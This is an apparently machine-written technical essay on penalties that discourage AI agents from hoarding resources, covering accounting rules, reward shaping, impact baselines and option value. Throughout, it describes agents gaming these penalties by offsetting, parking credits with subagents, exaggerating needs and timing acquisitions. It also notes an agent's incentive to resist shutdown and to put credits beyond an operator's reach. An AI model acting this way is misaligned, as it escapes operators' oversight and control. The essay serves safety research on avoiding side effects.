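Legal ownership is a poor measure of an AI agent's stock, because the accounts and machines it uses normally belong to a company or a person. If the ledger counted only what the agent owned, its stock would be zero under all four plans. Counting everything the agent has access to would overstate its stock. Suppose the common pool holds 10,000 credits and the agent can draw on it without asking. Its stock would include all 10,000 before it starts, and drawing 500 would not change that figure. Ten agents sharing the pool would each show a stock of 10,000. For shared resources, it makes more sense to count what the agent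 has drawn or reserved, because other users can no longer use that part.

This rule fails for credentials, because a password gives access without taking anything away from its owner. Suppose a password opens an account with 2,000 credits. If the ledger omits it, the agent has a reason to collect passwords instead of credits. If the ledger counts all 2,000, the agent loses 20 points at λ = 0.01 for opening a file that happens to contain the password, which gives it a reason to avoid configuration files it needs to read. It would be better to charge the agent when it uses the password or stores it for later, though the designer would have to be able to detect both.

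The ledger should count borrowed credits in full, without subtracting the debt. An agent that borrows 400 credits and owes 400 has a net worth of zero, but it can still run 400 credits' worth of jobs. If the ledger subtracted debts, the agent could hold any amount without penalty by owing the same amount. An unused credit line is more like the pool, since the agent could draw on it but has not yet taken anything.

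An agent can avoid a charge on held resources by giving them away in exchange for a promise to return them. In step 2, an agent following HOARD could give its 495 excess credits to a colleague who agrees to hand them back in step 10. It would then have no excess at the end of steps 2 to 9 and would save 39.6 points. Giving the credits to a subagent, a second program that works for the first, has the same effect. The designer could count promised resources, discounted for the risk that the promise isn't kept, but informal promises leave few records.

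An agent can have a lot of power while possessing little. Tarsney illustrates this with a group of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend therefore has complete power over the order. An agent whose user approves every request is in a similar position, because it can obtain whatever it asks for while holding nothing. A charge on resources held does not penalize this power, so the user's willingness to refuse matters as much as the size of the penalty.

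Control also depends on who can take a resource back. In the model by Gans, an agent's possessions are secure only against anyone weaker. An operator who can cancel a key or reclaim credits is in the stronger position, so 500 credits on the operator's own cluster are less worrying than 500 on an outside account it cannot reach. The formulas above charge the same for both. A designer could set a higher rate for resources that nobody else can reclaim, which would give the agent a reason to keep any surplus where people can reclaim it.

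### Permission and the developers' rules

The formulas treat the allotment as a number, but permission usually also specifies where the resources may come from and what they may be used for. Suppose an agent has used 60 of its 100 credits and takes 50 more from a colleague's account without asking. It now holds 90 credits, so the holding charge is zero. The acquisition charge is half a point, the same as if the colleague had agreed. Neither charge applies when an agent spends 30 credits of its allotment on a project of its own.

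Permission can also change during a task. If a user approves another 500 credits halfway through, the designer has to decide whether to raise the allotment from 100 to 600. If the allotment stays the same, the agent loses reward for accepting resources that the task may require. If the allotment rises, the new credits carry no penalty, and the agent gains by persuading the user to approve more than it needs. One compromise is to raise the allotment only when the user or developer offers the resources unprompted, and to apply a reduced penalty to resources the agent requested. Even then, the agent might exaggerate its difficulties to prompt an offer.

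The OpenAI document ranks instructions by authority, which determines who can give permission. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions and then the user's. Text from a tool, such as a web page, has no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some to it. A developer's limit of 100 credits would therefore override a user's offer of 500, and a web page advertising free computing time could not by itself authorize an agent to take it. The document also describes a setting that lets OpenAI or a developer limit consumption by capping the number of tokens a model generates. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details of a task themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

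Anthropic's corresponding document, *Claude's Constitution*, gives highest priority to Claude not undermining appropriate human means of overseeing AI, such as telling a model to stop. An agent that moved credits to an account its operator could not reach would be harder to stop, however few credits it moved. This is another reason to charge more for resources that people cannot reclaim.

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents intend, so the texts are evidence of what the developers want, not of what the agents do. The documents also work differently from a charge, because a rule against taking a stranger's credits applies however much the credits are worth to the agent. Under a charge with λ = 0.01, an agent loses 5 points for taking 500 credits, so it will take them if it has a use for them worth 6.

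Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but accepts that rules make more sense when mistakes would be severe, when an agent's judgment may be unreliable, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Taking resources without permission can meet all of these conditions. A designer could therefore forbid it and charge only for holding resources that the agent is allowed to take but does not need.

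## Net and gross accounting

The acquisition charge uses gross accounting: it adds up everything the agent takes and deducts nothing for later returns or spending. Net accounting charges for the change in stock, so each outflow cancels an equal inflow. The charge for one step is

λ × (Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ) = λ × (Aₜ − Rₜ − Cₜ)

At λ = 0.01, with no discounting, the four plans on the cluster come out as follows:

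| Plan | Net change in stock | Net charge | Reward after charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEND | −40 | −0.4 | 20.4 |
| BORROW | −10 | −0.1 | 20.1 |
| HOARD | +495 | 4.95 | 15.05 |
| BURN | 0 | 0 | 20 |

HOARD still ranks last. But BURN incurs no charge, because the 500 credits the agent uses up cancel the 500 it took. The charge for SPEND is negative, so the agent gains 0.4 points for using 40 credits. It would gain another 0.6 by destroying the remaining 60.

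Unlike gross accounting, net accounting gives the agent a reason to return what it has taken. An agent that has followed HOARD through step 2 can recover 4.95 points by returning its 495 excess credits or, as with the holding charge, by destroying them.

A refund for every outflow also rewards offsetting, in which an agent collects the reward for an effect and then undoes the effect to reduce its penalty. *Worrying about the Vase* quotes an example from Victoria Krakovna in which an agent earns a reward for saving a vase and then breaks it, because its penalty is lowest when the outcome matches what would have happened without the agent. A net charge on credits can encourage the same behavior. An agent tasked with raising 500 credits for a project loses 5 points for raising them, collects the reward, and then burns the credits to get the 5 points back.

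### Counting only increases

The simplest repair is to charge for rises in the stock and ignore falls:

λ × max(Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ, 0)

The agent then gains nothing by using credits under SPEND, and it loses 5 points under BURN. However, it no longer gets a refund for returning anything, and it loses 4 points under BORROW. For these four plans, the total equals the gross acquisition charge.

A designer could instead apply the cut-off once, to the difference between the final and initial stocks. The agent would then receive no penalty for BORROW, but it would also receive none for BURN.

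Charging for changes in both directions is worse. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of work on penalties for side effects, compares an "absolute" penalty, which counts every difference, with a "truncated" one, which counts only decreases. An absolute charge on stock would take points from the agent even for giving credits back. BORROW would lose 8.1 points, for 400 credits in and 410 out, while HOARD would lose only 5.05.

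Deducting returns but not consumption works better, making the charge λ × (Aₜ − Rₜ). HOARD and BURN then lose 5 points each, while SPEND and BORROW lose nothing. By the stock and flow identity, Aₜ − Rₜ equals the change in stock plus Cₜ, so adding a consumption charge to the net charge, at the same rate per credit, gives the same result. For the cluster, Aₜ − Rₜ is the amount by which the agent has run down the pool. However, the designer needs records that distinguish returns from other outflows, because two readings of the agent's balance cannot show the difference.

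### How the changes add up

Number the steps from 0, so that S₀ is the allotment and Sₜ is the stock after t steps. Without discounting, the net changes over ten steps add up to

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (S₁₀ − S₉) = S₁₀ − S₀

Every stock between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. An agent following BORROW would have the same net charge if it took and returned 400,000 credits instead of 400.

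*All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar property for a side-effect penalty whose size depends only on the agent's final impact on its environment. In small simulated grids, the paper's penalties prevented side effects and still let the agent finish its task. Penalizing only the final impact makes sense for a vase that an agent moves and puts back. For resources, the result depends on what the designer counts as the final state. Under BURN, the agent's own stock returns to 100 credits, but the pool is still 500 short, so a penalty on the final state of the whole cluster would count the loss.

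With discounting, the cancellation is incomplete. The stock S₁, for example, enters the first change with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of −γ, which leaves 1 − γ. Over an endless task the sum is

(S₁ − S₀) + γ(S₂ − S₁) + γ²(S₃ − S₂) + … = −S₀ + (1 − γ)(S₁ + γS₂ + γ²S₃ + …)

The term −S₀ is the same for every plan. The rest is a holding charge on the whole stock, at a rate of λ(1 − γ) per credit per step. At λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this rate is 0.001 points, a tenth of the rate under the holding charge with the same λ. At γ = 0.99, it is 0.0001 points.

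The small charge comes from discounting. The agent loses λ when it takes a credit and regains λ when it gives the credit up, but the later refund is worth less. Under BURN, it loses 5 points in the first step and regains 5 one step later. At γ = 0.9, the refund is worth 4.5 points, so the net loss is half a point. If the agent never gives up a credit, it loses the full λ.

Like any holding penalty that covers the allotment, this one rewards the agent for throwing away credits it was given. As before, a penalty per credit consumed prevents this once it exceeds h/(1 − γ). Here the holding penalty h is λ(1 − γ), so the threshold is λ for any discount factor γ.

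The formula also requires the stock to stay below some ceiling. At γ = 0.9, if the stock kept growing by 12% per step, the charges would grow faster than discounting shrinks them, and they would have no finite total.

### A net charge with no effect

A slightly different net charge does not change the agent's best policy. This result comes from work on reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a well-known failure from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a football agent that earns a bonus for touching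 the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell solved this problem in 1999 by counting movement in both directions. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Their theorem, as Bahrpeyma (2026) restates it in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, is that this addition leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

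The stock is part of the state, so −λS can serve as a potential. The matching charge is λ(γSₜ₊₁ − Sₜ), and if the stock is bounded and the task is endless, the discounted sum without λ is

(γS₁ − S₀) + γ(γS₂ − S₁) + γ²(γS₃ − S₂) + … = −S₀

All the later stocks cancel, so at λ = 0.01 an agent with an allotment of 100 credits gains 1 point whatever it does.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent takes 500 extra credits in its first step and keeps them forever. Taking them adds 4.5 points to its charge in that step. In every later step, its charge is half a point lower than it would be without the extra credits, because γ × 500 − 500 = −50. Discounted to the first step, these reductions total exactly 4.5 points, so the charge gives the agent no reason to leave the credits in the pool.

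The general proof starts from the value of an action in state s, which is the expected next reward plus γ times the best value available afterwards. Klassen subtracts Φ(s) from both sides and rearranges the result into the same equation for the shaped reward. Every action in a state therefore changes in value by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The same holds for any policy, so the charge cannot make hoarding less attractive than an alternative, even when the two are close in value.

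This also explains what the ordinary net charge does, since

Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ = (γSₜ₊₁ − Sₜ) + (1 − γ)Sₜ₊₁

In an endless task, only the second part, the small holding charge, can change the best policy. Multiplying the new stock by γ, as shaping code normally does, removes that charge.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potentials with gravity, where the potential energy needed to move between two places doesn't depend on the route. It also proves the converse: if a bounded reward gives the same discounted total along every endless path from a given starting state, it must have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Provided the agent could in principle choose among the possible next states, only additions of this form leave the best policy unchanged for every task reward and every compatible environment. People who shape rewards want this guarantee, but a designer who wants to discourage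 hoarding needs a penalty that can change the best policy.

Such a charge can still affect an agent while it is learning. According to Bahrpeyma, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for agents that keep a table of estimated values and follow suitable rules for choosing actions, adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to starting the table at Φ instead of zero. With Φ = −λS, the agent would start by valuing a state with 600 credits at −6 points and one with 100 credits at −1. It might avoid large stocks early in training and stop avoiding them as its estimates improved, so the charge could look effective in a short test.

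### Tasks that end with stock in hand

The guarantee can fail when a task ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, so the potential added by the last step is never subtracted. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives this leftover term, γᴺΦ(s_N), for a task that ends in state s_N after N steps.

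His example has two possible endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, they are worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

For a charge on stock, the leftover term is λγᴺ times the final stock. After ten steps at λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is about 2.07 points for HOARD and 0.21 for SPEND, so the charge discourages hoarding. This effect weakens as the task gets longer. If HOARD lasted 50 steps and ended with the same 595 credits, the term would be only 0.03 points.

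Grześ restores the guarantee by setting the potential to zero in whichever state a task ends, including when a fixed time limit ends it. On the cluster, this would mean refunding the agent for all the credits it still held. This repair is correct for shaping but would make a penalty ineffective, because it removes the only part of the charge that affects the agent's choices.

He also rejects his own earlier suggestion to cancel the shaping reward in the last step, because that only moves the problem back one step. If a designer waived the stock charge in step 10, the leftover term would depend on the stock after step 9, and the agent could draw any number of credits in step 10 without penalty.

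### The length of a step

Gains and uses within one step cancel if the designer only compares balances. BURN takes two steps, so readings after every step show a rise of 500 credits and then a fall of 500. If the agent did both within one step, the readings would show no change, and a charge on increases would be zero. The choice of how often to read the balance therefore changes the total increase on record, even though the agent does exactly the same things:

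| Plan | Reading every step | Reading every 2 steps | Reading every 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEND | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BORROW | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| HOARD | 500 | 495 | 495 |
| BURN | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The remedy is to meter acquisitions, returns and consumption separately as they happen. Designers can't do this if the service reports only a daily net balance, whatever formula they use.

More frequent readings can never lower the total. If the stock rises by 5 and then falls by 3, a single reading at the end shows an increase of 2, while a reading after each change shows an increase of 5. Turner (2018) makes the same point about the penalty in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early version of attainable utility preservation. The penalty adds up absolute changes, so dividing the same behaviour into finer steps can raise the sum but never lower it.

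For credits, the total stops growing once the log records every transfer. Other resources have no such limit. If a program writes and deletes a one-gigabyte temporary file 100 times, a fine enough log shows 100 gigabytes acquired, though the program never held more than one. Measurement errors add up too. A battery gauge that alternates between one unit too high and one unit too low rises by 2 units at every second reading. After 1,000 readings, the log would count about 1,000 units as acquired, even though the battery's charge had stayed the same.

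The designer must therefore fix the length of a step before choosing λ, and a λ that works with hourly readings may be far too high with readings every second. Turner partly deals with this by dividing his penalty by the penalty for a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. This adjusts the overall scale, but the penalty still grows as the steps get shorter.

He also considers comparing the end of a whole plan with its start, which would make the length of a step irrelevant. He objects that the agent's preferences would then change partway through. Suppose an agent with 100 credits plans to take 500 and return them, for a net change of zero. If it replans after taking them, with 600 as its new starting point, keeping them also gives a net change of zero, so it no longer has a reason to return them. A designer can prevent this particular reversal by always comparing the agent's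 credits with its original allotment, as long as the agent has a record of that number.

### Debt and net worth

Net accounting can also deduct what an agent owes. A loan then leaves the agent's net worth (its stock minus its debts) unchanged. Suppose an agent with 100 credits borrows 400 and then uses 300:

| Moment | Credits held | Credits owed | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loan | 100 | 0 | 100 |
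| After borrowing 400 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| After using 300 | 200 | 400 | −200 |

Between the second and third rows, the agent runs three times as many jobs as its own credits would have paid for. A charge on increases in net worth would be zero throughout. If the charge also counted decreases as negative amounts, the agent would gain 3 points at λ = 0.01 for using the 300 credits, even though it can no longer repay the loan in full.

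The penalty would also come at the wrong time. If the lender forgave the debt after the last row, the agent would lose 4 points because its net worth rose by 400, even though it had no new credits to spend. It would have lost no points when it borrowed the 400 credits and became able to spend them on anything.

Debts limit what an agent can do later, since it can't spend credits on a job next month if it has to return them next week. Net worth is therefore a reasonable measure of what the agent can keep, if the lender can enforce repayment. The holding charge should still cover borrowed credits in full, but a separate record of the 400 credits the agent owes would let the operator check whether it repays them.

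## Resources acquired for a time and then returned

Under BORROW, the agent takes 400 credits in step 1 and returns them all in step 4. How much that loan costs the agent depends on the accounting. The table gives the charge on the borrowed credits alone, before multiplying by λ, with γ = 0.99 in the one row that uses discounting:

| Charge | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gross acquisition | 400 | 400 |
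| Net, without discounting | 400 − 400 | 0 |
| Net, with discounting | 400(1 − 0.99³) | about 11.9 |
| Holding | 400 × 3 steps | 1,200 |

The discounted net charge is above zero only because the refund comes later. The holding charge is measured in credit-steps (one credit held for one step), so a designer would normally pair it with a smaller λ. If the agent kept the 400 credits for 69 steps, the gross charge would still be 400 and the undiscounted net charge still zero, but the discounted net charge would rise to about 200 and the holding charge to 27,600.

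### What a loan should cost

There is a good case for not penalizing an agent for resources it returns. Once the agent has returned the credits, the pool is back to its original size and the agent can do no more with its stock than it could before. A penalty on final impact alone, like the one Griffin and colleagues propose, would therefore not penalize the loan. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of such penalties, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that some tasks require a temporary effect that we want the agent to undo afterwards. Their example is a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it before leaving. A penalty on gross acquisition is also the same for borrowing as for keeping, so it gives an agent that needs a machine for an hour no reason to return it.

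The case against exempting returned resources from a penalty is that an agent can do a lot before it returns them. For example, it could borrow 1,000 machines for an hour, use them to guess the password to another company's server, and still have the password after returning every machine. It might also use borrowed computing power to work out a plan that it then follows for months. Neither the agent's final stock of machines nor the lender's would show any of this.

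A holding charge covers such loans to some extent. For machines, it is based on machine-hours, as is a consumption charge if the designer meters hours reserved, so the two measure borrowed equipment in the same way. Borrowing 1,000 machines for one hour counts as 1,000 machine-hours. However, so does borrowing one machine for 1,000 hours, which would be much less use against a password that changes every day. A designer worried about short bursts could charge each hour for the square of the excess, which gives 1,000,000 for the large loan and 1,000 for the long one. That would also deter an agent from using the 1,000 machines to render a film. A charge on loans may limit how much an agent can do, but it is a poor substitute for rules about what the agent does with the equipment.

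### A reason to give it back

After step 3, the agent still has the 400 borrowed credits. Suppose that it must file a request to return them, that it loses half a point for doing so, and that λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

If the agent has already been penalized once for acquiring the credits, it keeps them, because filing a request to return them would lose it another half a point. With a 4-point refund for returning them, it would gain 3.5 points overall.

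But a refund gives the agent little reason to return the credits quickly. Waiting another step reduces the 3.5 points by only 1%, so the agent will keep the credits as long as they bring in more than 0.035 points per step. In a task with no discounting and a fixed end, it can wait until the last step without losing any of the refund. A holding charge, by contrast, deducts 4 points for each step of delay.

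The holding charge and the refund work well together if the refund covers only credits that reach the pool. The charge then penalizes delay. Burning the credits would also stop the charge, but only returning them earns the refund, so the agent returns them whenever the effort of doing so lowers its score by less than 4 points.

### Three baselines

To decide whether an agent has put things back, a designer needs a baseline, which is the state that the penalty compares with the present one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines. The *starting state* baseline is the state the world was in when the agent began. The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since then. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done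 nothing in place of its last action, with all its earlier actions unchanged.

For a stock of credits, the first two differ only if something else changes the stock. Suppose the operator adds 200 credits to every account in step 2, and an agent that borrowed 400 in step 1 simply keeps them:

| After step | Actual stock | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
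| 1 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 700 | 100 | 300 | 700 |
| 3 | 700 | 100 | 300 | 700 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is 600 credits above it after step 3. This gives the agent a reason to return its loan, but also to get rid of the 200 credits the operator gave it. Krakovna and colleagues call this second effect interference. In their example, an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it, because eating it would irreversibly change the starting state.

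If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent exceeds it by the 400 credits it borrowed. This comparison can be difficult because it requires forecasting what would have happened without the agent, but for credits, a ledger of the allotment and any later grants is often enough.

Under stepwise inaction, the agent loses points for the loan only in step 1. From step 2 on, doing nothing would leave it with the same 700 credits, so it loses no more points for keeping them and gains none for returning them.

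Turner and colleagues link each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to suit people's purposes. The starting state is the right baseline if people had arranged things well before the agent started. Inaction from the start is right if processes already under way at that point would have arranged things well. Stepwise inaction is right if people keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

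The last assumption is reasonable for long loans. If an agent borrowed a server six months ago and a team has since moved its website there, returning the server takes the website down. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm for this reason. They suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window, and the penalty compares its plan with doing nothing during that window. With a window of ten steps and a comparison at the end, the agent would not be penalized for borrowing credits that it returned in step 4. If it still had the credits after step 10, it would be penalized for them once, and they would become part of the next baseline. The agent could still avoid the penalty by arranging in step 10 for credits to arrive in step 11.

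### Offsetting and refunds

Refunds encourage offsetting, in which an agent reverses an earlier action to reduce its penalty. The earlier agent did this when it burned a project's 500 credits after collecting its reward for raising them, and an agent that returns a loan is also offsetting. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that offsetting can be desirable or undesirable, depending on whether the effect is part of the task. An agent should therefore return credits it borrowed to do a job, but leave the project's credits alone, since raising them was the task.

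A penalty on stock cannot make this distinction. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) traces the problem to the task reward. Designers usually reward an agent for finishing a task, but not for the consequences that made the task worth doing. In our example, the designer rewarded the agent for raising the money, but not for the project still having it a week later.

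Krakovna and her co-authors therefore suggest rewarding every state in which the task remains done. The agent might earn 6 points for each step in which the project has its 500 credits, instead of 20 points once. Burning the credits would then recover 5 points but lose at least 6.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns rewards along the way. An agent that keeps earning after its work is done also has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline. The shutdown objection seems most serious for our example, because the agent would earn 6 points per step just for staying switched on.

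*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post by Victoria Krakovna under her forum name, proposes another remedy. If the agent receives rewards only for completing tasks, the designer can restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a reward. This protects the project's credits, since burning them no longer brings the agent closer to its baseline. However, if the agent still had 400 borrowed credits when it received its reward, they would also become part of the new baseline, and it would have no further reason to return them.

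For loans, a designer can avoid much of this by withholding the task reward until the lender has its credits back. The designer can also choose not to count the credits that the task is meant to raise, so that the agent is neither penalized for raising them nor rewarded for burning them. The designer must then know in advance which resources are the goal of the task and which are only means to it, but for credits this is usually clear.

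### Charging each action separately

Under Turner's 2018 proposal, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, later actions cannot reduce the penalty an agent has already received. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and adds the absolute difference, which is never negative, to the total. Turner presents this as a proof that the agent cannot gain by undoing an effect afterwards.

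Turner's penalty measures attainable utility, but we can apply the same design to stock. As calculated earlier, an absolute charge deducts 8.1 points for BORROW at λ = 0.01. It would deduct only 4.1 if the agent used 10 credits and kept the 400. The design removes the reward for undesirable offsetting, but it also penalizes the agent 4 points for returning a loan.

Another rule in the post makes repayment even less attractive. Turner counts past penalties against any plan that includes an action, but not against doing nothing. The rule is meant for an agent that makes a new plan after each failure and would otherwise ignore past penalties. Suppose a task is worth 20 points and each attempt uses up 400 newly acquired credits, for a penalty of 4 points. Without the rule, the agent expects a net gain of 16 points from each attempt, so a run of bad luck could keep it drawing credits indefinitely.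 If past penalties count, a fifth attempt after four failures would bring the total penalty to 20 points, and the agent would have nothing to gain from it.

But repaying a loan is also an action. An agent that has finished its task scores zero if it does nothing and −8 if it repays 400 credits, losing 4 points for repaying and 4 for having borrowed.

### Immediate and long-term penalties

The time of the comparison matters as much as the baseline. An agent might gain an advantage that fades before its plan ends, such as Turner's example of a temporary self-improvement, and a comparison at the end would miss it. Turner therefore computes two penalties for each action and applies the larger. The long-term penalty compares the result of acting and then waiting until the end of the plan with the result of waiting throughout. The immediate penalty starts measuring at the next step.

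Krakovna and colleagues (2018) use an average over all later steps instead. If Dₖ is the difference the action makes k steps later, assuming the agent does nothing more, the average is

(1 − γ)(D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …)

We can apply both methods to the stock of credits in a ten-step plan, with γ = 0.99 for the average:

| Action in step 1 | Immediate difference | Difference after step 10 | Larger of the two | Discounted average |
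|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease 400 credits until step 4 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 11.9 |
| Borrow 400 credits with no automatic return | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Order 400 credits to arrive in step 8 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 372.8 |
| Book 400 credits from step 3 until step 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.6 |

Taking the larger difference penalizes the lease, but as heavily as a permanent gain. It misses the booking because those credits arrive and expire between the two measurements. Turner's own penalty is less likely to miss such a booking, since attainable utility includes what the agent could achieve later with credits it has already booked. However, he acknowledges that when an action has a large immediate effect and a different long-term effect, his penalty counts only the larger. His remedy amounts to doubling the weight of the penalty, which works because twice the larger of two numbers is at least their sum.

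The average penalizes all four actions, but it penalizes the two temporary ones very little. The figure for the lease is 400(1 − 0.99³), the same as the discounted net charge on BORROW. Lowering γ in the average to 0.5 would raise the lease's figure to 350 credits but reduce the figure for the step 8 order to about 3. The designer therefore has to choose between emphasizing brief advantages and emphasizing delayed ones, because no single γ does both well.

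### Leases that expire and loans that don't

Two agents can hold the same credits for the same time and incur different penalties, depending on what happens if they do nothing. Suppose one agent leases 400 credits that go back automatically in step 4 unless it renews. Another borrows 400 that it keeps until it repays them. With an absolute charge on stock, stepwise inaction as the baseline and λ = 0.01, they lose the following points:

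| What the agent does | Step 1 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the lease expire | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Renews the lease | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Repays the loan | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Keeps the borrowed credits | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The agent with the lease does better by letting the credits go, while the agent with the loan does better by keeping them. If the penalty counted only gains, the agent with the loan would not be penalized for repaying in step 4, but it still would not benefit from doing so.

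Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an agent that opens its front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. Under stepwise inaction with a forecast of later effects, the agent loses points for the vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open incurs no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues recommend inaction from the start as the baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. The same baseline would give an agent a reason to repay a loan.

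A designer who prefers the stepwise baseline, which penalizes actions separately, can instead use short leases to make the penalty depend on time. If the agent can acquire credits only on three-step leases, it must renew in steps 4, 7 and 10 to keep 400 credits through step 10, and it loses 16 points in all. With one-step leases, it would lose 4 points per step and 40 in total, the same as under a holding charge.

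The agent can sometimes change the default itself. If it switches on automatic renewal in step 1, it keeps the credits by doing nothing and loses 4 points only once, so an operator should not offer that option. It can also schedule an automatic repayment when it takes out a loan, which turns the loan into a lease. Turner calls such advance arrangements "ex ante offsetting" and proposes to penalize actions that do nothing for the agent's own goal. That would penalize some attempts to evade the penalty, but also the scheduled repayment.

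Leases also carry a risk, because doing nothing is not always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, which will probably crash if the agent driving it stops acting. If an agent stores the only copy of a dataset on leased disk space, letting the lease expire may delete the data. The agent would lose points for renewing the lease but not for letting the data disappear. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping expired storage intact for a few days, without giving the agent access, so that people can recover the files.

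## Consumption that cannot be undone

A consumption penalty measured in dollars can be the same for very different losses. An agent might have paid a contractor $100, burned $100 worth of diesel, or used up a vial of blood that cost $100 to collect and was the last from a patient who has since died.

The payment is a transfer, because the contractor now has the money. The world has lost only the contractor's afternoon, so a designer who charges for both the payment and the afternoon counts one loss twice. Burning diesel is replaceable use, because another $100 and a delivery will refill the tank. Using the vial destroys something that nobody can replace at any price.

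Some cases don't fit neatly into these categories. If the agent pays an anonymous account, the money still exists, but the operator may never recover it. Replacements can also be imperfect. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, notes that a forest regrown on land once cleared for farming may look just like the old one but differ ecologically.

When a resource can be replaced, a designer can penalize the agent by the cost of replacing it. But the $100 spent on collecting the vial of blood is a poor measure of what the lab loses when the vial is used up, because the loss depends on what someone might have done with the blood later.

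### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have studied this kind of loss since the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of an activity, in which case an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument in two periods. Developing land in the first period commits the owner to development in the second, whereas preserving it lets the owner choose after learning what each option is worth.

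The same reasoning applies to the vial, with invented figures. A routine test on the blood is worth 50 points now or 45 next year, when a new technique may be ready. The new technique has a 40% chance of working, which would make the vial worth 100 points, and otherwise yields nothing. Either test uses up the vial.

| Plan | Calculation | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Run the routine test now | 50 | 50 |
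| Keep the vial and commit now to next year's routine test | 45 | 45 |
| Keep the vial and commit now to the new technique | 0.4 × 100 | 40 |
| Keep the vial and choose next year | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 45 | 67 |

Fisher defines option value as the average result of choosing after the news arrives, minus the best average result of choosing beforehand. For the vial, that is 67 − 45 = 22 points. Option value can't be negative, because the lab could always ignore the news and follow its earlier plan. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because all the figures are plain averages.

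An agent that fixes its plan in advance values using the vial now at 50 points and keeping it at 45, so it uses the vial. If the designer penalizes it 22 points for doing so, using the vial is worth 28 points and the agent keeps it. Keeping the vial is then better by 17 points, as it is in the correct comparison of 67 with 50. Writers have used "option value" for both 22 and 17. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning, given that the lab keeps the vial (22), from the net value of keeping it (17).

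If the lab will know no more next year than it does now, keeping the vial is worth at most 45 points, so it should run the routine test today. It should also run the test today if it can collect another vial at a loss of 5 points. It would then collect the second vial only if the new technique works, for an average of 50 + 0.4 × 95 = 88 points.

But waiting can also cause irreversible losses. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that happens during a delay is irreversible too. Similarly, an agent that saves its last fire extinguisher for a worse fire may let the current one destroy the building.

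Few researchers have measured environmental option values, and their results vary widely. The OECD cites work on Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what respondents would pay. The Costa Rican result suggests that designers should estimate what a resource is worth before refining the value of waiting.

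### Unreachability and relative reachability

To calculate an option value, a designer needs the probability and worth of every later use. The 2018 paper on relative reachability by Krakovna and colleagues needs neither, because it measures which states of the world the agent can still bring about. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

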